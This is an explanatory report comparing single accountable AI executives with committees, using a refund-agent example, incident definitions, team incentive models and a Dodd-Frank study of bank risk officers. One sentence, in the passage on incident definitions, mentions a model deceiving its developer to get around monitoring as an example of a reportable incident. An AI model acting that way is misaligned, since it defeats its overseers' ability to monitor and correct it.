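# Does Naming a Single Accountable Executive for AI Make Deployment Safer?

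## What does it mean to name one executive for AI, and what would count as success?

An accountable executive for AI is the one senior person who must answer for how an organization uses artificial intelligence, even when other people choose, build and run the systems. Some organizations create a new post, usually called chief AI officer. Others add AI to an existing executive's job, and many leave it to a committee. People who favour a named executive hope for fewer harmful failures, quicker discovery of those that happen, and less trouble with regulators. It is mostly unknown whether the arrangement achieves any of this. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), a review by the British standards body BSI, reports little evidence that any one model of governance consistently beats the others or is best at preventing failures.

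### Who answers for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether to grant a refund, and pays it. The retailer promises sixty days for returns, but the agent applies a shorter limit and for six weeks refuses refunds to customers who are entitled to them. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, gives nearly the same example of an agent that overlooks an extended returns policy.

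The company itself is answerable to outsiders for its AI. The CMA advises that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if a supplier designed the agent, and that a breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for the misleading advice. According to Hitachi, the chatbot had been in service for months with the misinformation in plain text.

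So naming an executive does not change who pays. It settles who inside the company has to explain the six weeks, and whose job it was to prevent them. That depends on the arrangement:

- With a single owner, one person goes to the chief executive and explains. It might be the chief AI officer or the head of customer service.
- An AI governance committee is a group of managers from several functions that reviews or approves uses of AI and shares responsibility for them. The lawyer read the terms, the security manager checked the agent's access to payments, and each can truthfully report that their own part was in order.
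- A board committee is a group of directors that oversees one subject, such as risk or technology, for the full board. Its members would question managers about the failure, perhaps at a meeting months later. They answer for the quality of oversight and would probably never have seen the returns rule.
- In a mixed arrangement, an executive owns the result while a committee advises or must consent, and a board committee may receive reports. The US government has a version of this. Federal agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, and the larger ones 90 days to convene a governance board as well, according to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*.

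The executive accountable for AI need not be a chief AI officer. BSI distinguishes four ways companies assign responsibility for AI: to a chief AI officer, to an existing executive with a wider remit, to governance councils, or to business units. When business units are responsible, each system has an owner, but the company as a whole may not.

### Answering for the result, and the power to change it

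The person accountable for an AI system seldom does most of the work on it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information and media regulator, IMDA, includes a case study of how PwC Singapore divides these roles for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A technology risk team advises on controls, a group called the AI Factory builds and monitors the application, and users check each draft. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. IMDA says responsibility needs to be assigned carefully because many parties work on an agent at different stages, which diffuses accountability. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance research, recommends allocating accountability before deployment instead of reconstructing it after an incident, when the people involved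 have an incentive to deflect blame.

A title also doesn't guarantee authority, and an executive without authority answers for results that other people control. The refund agent's owner most needs the power to spend, hire, delay and stop. They may need to pay for a log of every refusal, hire reviewers who know returns law, and delay the launch when tests go badly. The power to stop the agent is the hardest to use, because switching it off in the week before Christmas means finding people to answer the phones.

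A US federal agency can have a chief AI officer and still make someone else accountable for a given system. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to stop using high-impact AI when they cannot properly mitigate its risks. The memo has the chief AI officer "champion" the agency's AI goals, but it lets agency heads delegate accountability for accepting risk to "appropriate officials throughout the agency".

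Committees can have just as little influence. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, a committee may exist and meet without any record of it changing a deployment decision. This suggests testing either a committee or an executive by asking for the last launch they delayed. An organization can also have both. The scoring scheme in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies of AI developers, has one item for an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources" and another for a committee that advises management on risk. Each carries 16.7% of the marks for advice and challenge.

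### Why risk and security executives serve as comparisons

A chief AI officer is in charge of an organization's AI, often both promoting its use and managing its risks. A chief risk officer, a role most common in banks, measures and limits the risks a firm takes. A chief information security officer protects an organization's data and computer systems. New York's financial regulator requires every firm under its cybersecurity rule to designate a chief information security officer, who must report in writing to the senior governing body at least once a year (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Cybersecurity governance*). DFS (2023) defines this officer as the person who oversees and implements the firm's cybersecurity program and enforces its cybersecurity policy.

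The two older posts are useful because researchers can follow firms for years before and after an appointment, and can compare appointments with bank losses or data breaches. The jobs also resemble the AI post, because risk and security executives oversee dangers that their colleagues create while earning the firm's money. Anyone accountable for a refund agent that the customer service department badly wants is in roughly the same position.

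The resemblance is weakest in the executive's purpose. BSI found that companies typically create chief AI officer posts to drive AI strategy, speed up adoption and manage AI budgets. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes federal chief AI officers as responsible for both ensuring compliance and championing their agency's strategy. A closer match in a bank would be a chief risk officer who also ran the lending business. The records of failures also differ. Large bank losses show up in the accounts, and many laws require firms to give notice of data breaches, but a refund wrongly refused by an AI system may leave no record outside the customer's inbox.

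### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which many others borrow, requires actual harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so a single wrongly refused refund can qualify. If a reviewer catches the refusal before it reaches the customer, the event is a near miss, which the OECD classes as a hazard.

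*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares other definitions of an incident, which cover different events. The public AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event", so it could include the refusal that the reviewer caught. The EU AI Act's narrower category of "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. One refused refund would almost certainly not qualify. California's SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models, but it includes some events that haven't yet caused harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

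The definitions differ largely because they serve different purposes. A database built for learning benefits from including near misses. A legal definition triggers duties (under the AI Act a firm has between two and fifteen days to report, depending on the harm), so lawmakers have reason to keep it narrow. Nobody has settled how to count repeated failures, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If one faulty rule refuses 3,000 refunds, that could count as one incident or 3,000. Perset and Aranda allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one, which helps in judging severity but doesn't settle how many to count. Any comparison between firms has to set a counting rule first, or differences in counting will obscure any difference in governance.

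### The three outcomes

The incident rate is the number of incidents relative to how much the organization uses AI. Adjusting for use matters because a chief AI officer may be responsible for expanding it. If a retailer goes from 10 incidents in 100,000 refund decisions to 15 in 300,000, the number of incidents rises by half but the rate falls by half. More customers were still harmed, so an evaluation should report both figures.

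Detection time runs from the start of an incident to the organization's discovery of it. For the retailer, it was six weeks. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them, so the dates are less firm than they look. A firm can also only time the incidents it finds. Suppose it has found five, after an average of ten days, and a new executive orders a search of old records that turns up two more, each of which had run for a year. The average detection time rises from 10 days to 111, even though the search was an improvement.

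Regulatory outcome covers what the authorities do: inquiries, orders, fines, compensation, or nothing. It is a poor gauge of safety on its own because penalties change when the law or the regulator's willingness to enforce it changes. The CMA fined the AA, a British motoring company, £4.2 million for misleading pricing and required substantial refunds, according to Travers Smith's *Consumer Law* (2026). That case, which did not involve AI, was the regulator's first infringement decision under a new enforcement regime. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses in California that use AI for customer service must try to get a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or call back. A firm could be compliant in December and in breach in January without changing its executive, committee or agent.

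### Why reported incidents can rise as a firm gets safer

Outsiders rarely see the incidents that occur. They see reported incidents, the ones that the firm detected and then disclosed:

reported incidents = incidents that occur × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a firm has 10 incidents in a year, detects half of them and reports all 5 it finds. It then appoints an accountable executive. The next year it has 8 incidents, detects 90% of them and again reports all it finds, which is about 7.2. Reports have risen by more than 40%, even though incidents have fallen by a fifth and undetected incidents have dropped from 5 to about 1. Another firm with 10 incidents that detected 90% of them but disclosed only a third of those would report 3, and would appear the safest if judged by reports alone.

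A count of reports is therefore of little use without separate evidence on at least one of the other terms. Automatic monitoring alone will not supply that evidence. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A company can estimate the share detected by planting known errors. If a retailer adds 20 wrong refund decisions to the record and its reviewers find 10, they are probably catching about half of the real errors, provided the planted ones are no easier to spot.

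### Why comparing firms with and without a named executive misleads

Even with perfect counts, simply comparing firms that have a named executive with firms that don't would be misleading. Firms often appoint someone after a failure, so those with a named executive would have worse histories, and the appointment would appear to have caused the failures that prompted it. This is known as reverse causation. The same timing can also make the executive look effective, because a firm that appoints one after an unusually bad year will tend to have a better year next, whoever is in charge.

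The second problem is selection, because careful or well-funded firms may appoint an executive earlier and would have had fewer incidents anyway. Firms that formalize AI governance do differ from the rest. BSI reports that 34% of large enterprises have a governance programme, compared with 16% of small and medium-sized ones. Among organizations more than ten years old, 63% have a dedicated person or team for AI compliance, compared with 41% of those under five years old. Firms in high-risk sectors such as finance are also moving sooner. Size, age and sector plausibly affect both how often AI goes wrong and how soon anyone notices, and these biases may not cancel out.

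Researchers try to get round this by studying mandated adoption, where a law compels the appointment and the firm's own history or character matters less. If a law required every retailer with more than 1,000 employees to name an executive for AI, researchers could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the firms the law covers with the change in the firms it doesn't. If incidents per 100,000 decisions fell from 10 to 6 at the large retailers and from 9 to 7 at the small ones, the estimated effect of the law would be a reduction of 2, the drop of 4 minus the drop of 2. The estimate holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

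Regression discontinuity compares firms just above and just below the threshold. A retailer with 1,010 employees is much like one with 990, except that the law applies to the first, so the law probably caused any sudden change in incidents at 1,000 employees. The method fails if firms hold their headcount at 999 to escape the rule, and its result may not apply to a company of 50,000. Both methods also measure the effect of appointments that the law forced firms to make. A firm that only wants to comply can give someone the title without the power to spend, hire, and delay or stop deployments. A finding of no effect would then be weak evidence about executives who have those powers.

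Neither method fixes errors in the incident count. If the new executives find and disclose more of what goes wrong, even a flawless difference-in-differences study of reported incidents could lead researchers to conclude that appointing them made AI more dangerous.

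## Why might a single owner do better or worse than a committee?

The case for a single owner starts from how hard it often is to say who was responsible for a failure in a large organization. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. In the case of the refund agent, several managers and a supplier each had a part, and none of them decided to cheat anyone.

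### Many hands and free riders

People in such a chain can readily excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse works for one person it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how the organization works and to change it, or recommend changes, before something goes wrong. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the failure itself.

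The overseers can be individuals or a group, so this is an argument for clear assignment more than for a single executive. Thompson also wants them to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult. The head of customer service knows the returns policy but badly wants the agent to succeed, while an internal auditor with no stake in the launch may not know about the sixty days.

Economists have a similar worry, based on incentives. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied free riding, in which team members put in too little effort because they share the result. Border's (2004) lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, describe the problem as one where members can observe what the team produces but not one another's effort. Suppose three reviewers share a bonus pool equally, and one of them could spend a weekend testing the refund agent. The reviewer values the weekend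 at £300, and the tests would save the pool £600 in expected penalties, so the team as a whole would gain. But the reviewer's share of the saving is only £200, so the reviewer skips the tests. A sole owner who bore the full £600 would run them. With n members sharing equally, a member gains from doing a check only if it saves the team more than n times the value of the time that member spends on it.

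Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider run an incentive scheme in which the team's total pay need not equal what it produces. The outsider could, for example, withhold everyone's bonus after a bad result, so a member who skimps on one check risks losing the whole bonus. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that such a scheme doesn't generally produce the right effort when members dislike risk, and analysed a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one of them when the result is poor. Few companies will want to use that contract for an AI committee, but limiting the committee's size is more practical. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the joint result. On that reasoning, a committee of three should suffer less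 from free riding than a committee of twelve.

A sole owner also has an incentive problem if some parts of the job are easier to measure than others. An executive in charge of both adopting AI and keeping it safe can point to forty launches at the end of the year, but has little evidence of the incidents they prevented. In *Teams versus individual accountability*, Corts (2007) built a model in which joint accountability can work better when this problem is severe. In some circumstances, it is even better for several people to share a task that is measured very poorly, as safety is.

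People may also hold back when no bonus is at stake because others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, warns that responsibility can become diffuse when organizations say it belongs to everyone, but concludes that naming an owner matters less than building accountability into decision rights, performance systems and managers' authority. The evidence is a survey of 2,891 European leaders about how their organizations govern inclusive culture, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

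### Speed, and knowing whom to call

Suppose a call-centre worker notices on a Friday evening that the AI agent is refusing valid claims. If one executive can stop the agent, the worker needs one phone number. If only a committee can stop it, someone has to find the members and bring them up to date. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a rough measure of how long this takes. If each of n members needs r minutes to pass on what they know, a meeting takes n × r minutes, and talking in pairs takes n × r × (n − 1). Seven people who need ten minutes each will take 70 minutes in a meeting, or seven hours in pairs. An agent that handles 200 claims an hour would process another 1,400 in seven hours.

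Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, adds that coordination almost always causes delay, which perhaps does more harm when circumstances change quickly. But this is mostly an argument for having one person to call in an emergency. A committee can give a duty manager the power to switch the agent off while keeping the decision to launch or restart it, where another week of thought may help.

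### What a committee can offer

When one person makes all the decisions, the results depend heavily on that person's ability. Sah compares this with dividing wealth among investment managers whose ability is hard to judge in advance. On average, one manager earns the same return as ten, but the results vary more. If the same holds for AI, some companies that name a single executive will get an excellent one and others will get a very bad one. A study that compared only average incident rates could then find no difference between executives and committees, even if their worst cases differed greatly.

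A committee also brings more kinds of knowledge. Someone reviewing the refund agent needs to understand returns law, payment security and how language models fail, and few people know all three. Intel has a cross-functional council that reviews AI projects throughout their life, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* (RAI is short for responsible AI). A single executive can consult the same experts but may not ask the one who would object.

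A committee also makes bad news harder to bury. If an alarming test report goes only to the executive who promised a launch by Christmas, that executive may not pass it on. If five committee members have read it, all five would have to keep quiet, though sometimes they do. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence agencies, describes peer reviewers who miss errors because they are too alike in outlook or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them.

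### How the approval rule changes the errors

The strongest argument for a committee is that its members can catch one another's mistakes. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each of n members votes yes or no on a project, and the organization goes ahead if at least k approve. Members sometimes approve bad projects or reject good ones. Raising k lets fewer bad projects through but blocks more good ones.

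Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of dangerous deployments and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If three such reviewers make their errors independently, a majority approves a dangerous deployment only when at least two miss the danger. The chance of exactly two misses is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance of three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for a total of 10.4%. The same method gives the results for other rules. The last row adds an executive who has the same error rates and must also agree.

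| Who must approve | Dangerous deployments approved | Safe deployments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three, so that anyone can veto | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three, then an executive | 2.1% | 12.5% |

A majority vote of three reviewers approves fewer dangerous proposals than a single reviewer and also blocks fewer safe ones. Letting any one of the three approve is the least safe rule, and it is roughly what happens when a product manager can take a rejected proposal to another business unit. Giving each reviewer a veto almost eliminates dangerous approvals but blocks more than a quarter of safe proposals.

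Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how the harm from approving a dangerous deployment compares with the harm from blocking a safe one. Suppose the panel sees 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are dangerous. Under majority rule, it approves about 5 of the dangerous ones and blocks 27 of the safe ones. With a veto, it approves fewer than 1 dangerous deployment but blocks 257 safe ones. The veto blocks about 48 extra safe deployments for each extra dangerous one it stops, so it is worthwhile only if a dangerous deployment does more than 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That seems unlikely for refunds but may well be true for an agent that can change patients' prescriptions. Sah's general rule is that the committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which going ahead is worthwhile on average.

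The table doesn't account for free riding because it assumes that reviewers are as careful on a panel as they are alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) recognized that an organization's structure affects both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine, but their 1988 model mostly holds individual error rates fixed. If each member misses a share m of dangerous deployments, a majority of three misses 3m² − 2m³. If shared responsibility makes each member careless enough to miss 40%, the panel misses 35.2%, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer. The panel does worse than that reviewer once its members each miss more than about 29%. So the company should still prefer the committee if sharing the decision raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 25%, but it should prefer one person if the rate rises to 35%.

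A committee tolerates careless reviewing better when any one member can veto the launch. If each of three members independently misses 40% of dangers, all three miss the same danger only 6.4% of the time. The committee does better than one careful reviewer until each member's miss rate passes about 58%. But a reviewer who knows that two colleagues can also stop the launch has less reason to read the file carefully.

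### When members make the same mistake

Reviewers' errors are seldom fully independent. All three may read the same supplier's test report, or hear the chair's opinion before giving their own. If the three share one judgement, right or wrong, half the time and judge independently the other half, the majority misses 15.2% of dangerous deployments instead of 10.4%. It loses its advantage over a careful individual once each member misses more than about 25%.

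Correlation weakens the veto far more. Under the same assumption, its misses rise from 0.8% to 10.4%, and even if the members share a judgement only one time in ten, misses more than triple, to 2.7%. If they always agree, every rule gives the same result as a single reviewer but costs three times as much in salaries. A company that relies on a veto should therefore care more about its reviewers' independence than about adding a fourth. It could have them test different things and write down their verdicts before they meet.

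### Answering for the process or for the result

An organization can hold a single owner or a committee accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that experiments tend to favour process accountability. People who expected to explain their methods were less inclined to keep investing in failing projects, made better-calibrated probability judgements and searched for information more thoroughly. One explanation is that outcome accountability adds stress and requires people to be right without giving them guidance on how.

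Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organizations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to prepare for any objection, whereas employees usually know what the boss wants. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people think more self-critically. In a simulated meeting reported in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, at the expense of the most accurate. An AI executive who answers only to a chief executive impatient to launch is under the same pressure.

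Process accountability can also become a formality. A product team might complete a sixty-question risk form, get it signed and launch an agent that nobody has tested on a real returns policy. Advocates of outcome accountability say that it guards against this, because people are still held responsible for a bad result even if they completed the form properly.

But punishing people based on outcomes alone gives them a reason to manipulate the record. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and prepaying for services, which hurt the company as a whole. An executive who loses a bonus for every reported AI incident can protect it by preventing incidents, but it is easier, at least until someone finds out, to cut back on monitoring or classify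 complaints as misunderstandings.

Punishment may also change which errors people make without making them better at spotting danger. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at recognizing countries that are secretly developing nuclear weapons, but who differ in how many false alarms they will tolerate to avoid one miss. Likewise, an executive whom the board punishes only for harmful launches can reduce them by blocking more launches of every kind, including safe ones. If the board punishes only delay, the executive can approve more launches, including harmful ones.

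Holding people accountable for both process and outcomes may work better than either alone. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), people who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar approach at some financial firms, where traders earn more for higher returns but can lose their jobs for making "too much money" by breaking the firm's risk limits. The equivalent for AI would be to penalize an executive for a successful launch that skipped its safety tests.

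### Responsibility without authority

Thompson sets two conditions for holding someone morally responsible. The person's act or omission must have helped cause the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. An executive who warned against the refund agent but was overruled by the chief executive had little choice, and an executive acted in ignorance if the product team hid the test results. But Thompson still holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular mistake.

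An executive who meets neither condition but is named on the organization chart makes a convenient scapegoat. The company can dismiss the chief AI officer, announce that it has acted, and leave the untested returns rule in place for the next officer. This is unfair, and it weakens the incentive that naming someone was meant to create, because fear of punishment can't make people prevent harm they have no power to stop. They can respond by writing memos to protect themselves, particularly since prosecutions of security chiefs have shown that they may face criminal charges as well as dismissal. Colleagues may also take more risks once someone else is in charge of safety, a possible case of moral licensing.

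Committees are prone to the opposite failure, in which nobody takes any blame. Thompson gives the example of the commission on the September 11 attacks, which chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Members of a company's AI committee have to keep working together, so they have similar reasons to blame the process rather than individuals.

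The usual advice is to combine the two arrangements. When MIT Sloan Management Review asked 12 AI experts whether companies should centralize the management of responsible AI, half agreed, but 11 of the 12 favoured some mixture of central and distributed management. Their written answers are opinion rather than evidence about incidents. A central team with a very broad remit can also become a bottleneck, according to the article. In the table above, requiring an executive's approval as well as a majority vote cut dangerous approvals from 10.4% to 2.1%, but more than quadrupled the number of safe deployments blocked.

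### A field test from diversity programmes

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) provides the best field comparison of named staff and committees. It studied whether corporate diversity programmes brought more women and Black people into management in the United States. The researchers suspected that diversity goals fail when they are "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility". For 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, they combined employers' annual workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace had adopted each programme. Following each workplace over time allowed them to remove the effect of anything that stayed the same there, such as its industry.

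The figures below are estimated changes in the odds that a manager belongs to each group after a workplace adopted the measure. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
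| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

Only committees and full-time staff were followed by gains for all three groups. Affirmative action plans, which also assign responsibility to someone, came next. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring each worked somewhat better for at least one group in workplaces that had also assigned responsibility. Rating managers on diversity, the measure most like holding individuals accountable for outcomes, had mixed results.

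Committees did better than staff for women, and staff did slightly better for Black men. Judging by the published standard errors, only the difference for Black women looks clearly larger than chance. Kalev and colleagues think the two probably work differently, because staff centralize authority and accountability, while a committee may lead people from different departments to take responsibility for the goal. The gains were small in absolute terms, with committees raising Black women's share of management from about 1.4% to 1.8%.

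The government already required federal contractors to assign responsibility for affirmative action, and they gained less from full-time staff in some respects. The odds for Black women rose by about 23% at workplaces without federal contracts and 8% at those with them. Perhaps a dedicated person adds less where someone is already responsible.

The workplaces chose their own programmes, so a new chief executive who both set up a committee and promoted more women could account for some of the effect. Kalev and colleagues checked for this, for example by repeating the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted each programme, and got similar results. The analogy with AI is weaker than the statistics, because a full-time diversity officer need not be a senior executive, and neither the officer nor the committee had to stop a profitable launch at short notice. The outcome was also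 much easier to observe, because employers had to report the make-up of their management every year, whether or not they had a committee. A company with a new AI committee, however, may find incidents it would previously have missed.

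## Did appointing chief risk officers and risk committees make banks safer?

Researchers can use daily changes in a bank's share price to measure its risk without relying on the bank's own count of failures. It is hard to measure AI incidents without relying on companies' own counts. Many banks also had chief risk officers and risk committees well before companies began to appoint chief AI officers, and new rules in the United States forced the rest to add them.

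The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis, required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee made up of directors. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used these requirements as a natural experiment and concluded that neither made banks safer. Their study comes closest to a fair test of naming an executive, though it tested the committee much better than the officer.

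### Which banks had to change

The committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent director as its chair, and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert. The chief risk officer needed experience in assessing a bank's risks and had to report directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

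Many large banks already had a chief risk officer and a risk committee before the rules required them. Fifth Third Bancorp in Cincinnati had a risk and compliance committee under that name from 2003, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. Comparing banks above and below the thresholds would include many that the rules hardly changed, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked for the banks that had to do something new.

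The sample covered 94 listed banks whose assets reached $3 billion in at least one year from 2005 to 2015, for a total of 980 bank-years. Fifty-two of them had more than $10 billion in assets both when the Act passed and in mid-2014, when the regulators measured them. Thirty-eight of the 52 already had a risk committee and served as the control group, while the other 14 had to create one. The same procedure for chief risk officers left 23 banks above $50 billion, of which 19 already had an officer and only four did not.

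The researchers then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in risk at the banks that had to act with the change at those that already complied. They left out the years in which a bank was preparing to comply. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, they compared the years up to 2010 with those from 2013 onwards. Using large banks as the control group also helped because Dodd-Frank introduced stress tests and the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. If those rules affected both groups equally, the comparison cancels out their effect.

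They measured risk mainly by volatility, which is the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns over a year, and tail risk, which is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. They also looked at Moody's estimate of the chance that the bank would default within a year, and at how many derivatives it held for trading. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan.

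### What happened to risk

Bank shares became much less volatile after 2010, whether or not the banks had to add a risk committee or chief risk officer. Average daily volatility fell from 2.6% to 1.7% at the 14 banks that had to add a committee, and from 2.9% to 1.6% at the 38 that already had one. It fell from 2.5% to 1.3% at the four banks that had to add an officer, and from 3.2% to 1.7% at the 19 that already had one. In both comparisons, the drop in percentage points was slightly larger at the banks that already complied.

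The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, after adjusting for size, profitability, capital and other characteristics. A plus sign means more risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues published t-statistics instead of confidence intervals, so the 95% intervals in brackets are based on standard errors calculated by dividing each estimate by its t-statistic. They are approximate because the published estimates are heavily rounded.

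| What the bank had to add | Daily volatility (median 1.7%) | Loss on worst days (median 3.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk committee | +0.1 (−0.1 to +0.3) | +0.4 (−0.4 to +1.2) |
| A committee that met three of the legal conditions | −0.1 (−0.3 to +0.1) | −0.3 (−1.1 to +0.5) |
| A chief risk officer | +0.4 (+0.2 to +0.6) | +1.0 (+0.4 to +1.6) |
| A chief risk officer, leaving out 2008 and 2009 | −0.1 (−0.5 to +0.3) | – |

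The estimated effects of risk committees are close to zero, and their sign depends on how strictly the researchers defined a committee. The estimates are also imprecise. For having any risk committee, the interval for volatility runs from a fall of nearly a tenth of the typical level to a rise of about a fifth, which rules out a dramatic improvement but not a modest one.

Having to appoint a chief risk officer seems to have raised volatility by 0.4 points, or 23% of the typical level, and the interval excludes zero. But only four banks had to make the appointment, and with so few the usual formulas tend to give intervals that are too narrow. The increase also disappears when the data for 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Banks that already had an officer became more volatile during the crisis than the four that didn't, so their volatility fell more when it ended. The method wrongly treats that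 difference as an increase caused by the four appointments.

In the committee analysis, volatility fell by about 1.1 points across both groups after the law, but by only 0.2 points when the crisis years are excluded. Most of the 1.1-point fall probably came from the end of the crisis rather than from Dodd-Frank.

Risk committees did seem to help on one measure, the estimated chance of default, which was typically 0.41%. When the crisis years are excluded, it fell by about 0.24 percentage points more at banks that had to add a committee than at other banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues write in their conclusion that this effect disappears without those years, but their table still shows it for banks with any risk committee. This favourable finding is only one of many results, and they did not find it with their second method.

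The researchers used regression discontinuity to compare banks on either side of the $10 billion line, limiting the sample to banks with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion in the years after the Act passed. Banks above the line that had to add a committee were about as volatile as banks below it that had none. Under the stricter definition of a committee, the estimated difference in volatility was −0.2 points, but with only 75 bank-years of data, the interval runs from about −1.0 to +0.6. At the $50 billion line, the researchers found only three usable banks, two below and one above, so they could not test the effect of having a chief risk officer this way.

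*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, again found no evidence that either requirement affected risk. The researchers extended the data to 2018, added bad loans as a fifth measure of risk, and ran 120 versions of the analysis, according to *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary they wrote for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Risk did not change significantly in 83% of the versions, rose significantly in 14%, and fell significantly in 3%. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the falls are no more common than chance would suggest. The rises are more common, but the 120 versions reuse the same few banks, so the 17 rises are far from being 17 independent pieces of evidence against risk officers.

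### What the experiment could not test

A company that plans to give its officer real authority can learn very little from the Dodd-Frank study, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a chief risk officer if an executive had the word "risk" in their title. They counted a "chief credit risk officer" but not a "chief credit officer", so a bank could have changed groups just by changing an executive's title. The researchers could not tell from company filings whether the officer had the required experience or reported to the right people. They also did not distinguish officers who could close a trading position from those who could only write a memo about it.

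The link in timing between the requirement and the appointments is also weaker than the design implies. The Federal Reserve proposed the chief risk officer requirement in December 2011 and finalized it in March 2014. A bank that appointed one in early 2011 was therefore not complying with that rule, though it might have been following international banking guidance or its own judgement.

The comparison around $10 billion has a different weakness. Banks above that size had to run some of Dodd-Frank's stress tests as well as set up a committee, so the two effects are hard to separate. Comparing large banks with other large banks avoids this problem only if the other rules affected both groups equally.

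The researchers also dropped banks that failed or were acquired, even though collapse was the outcome the law most needed to prevent. If risk committees saved one bank in fifty from collapse, the effect would barely appear in the survivors' volatility.

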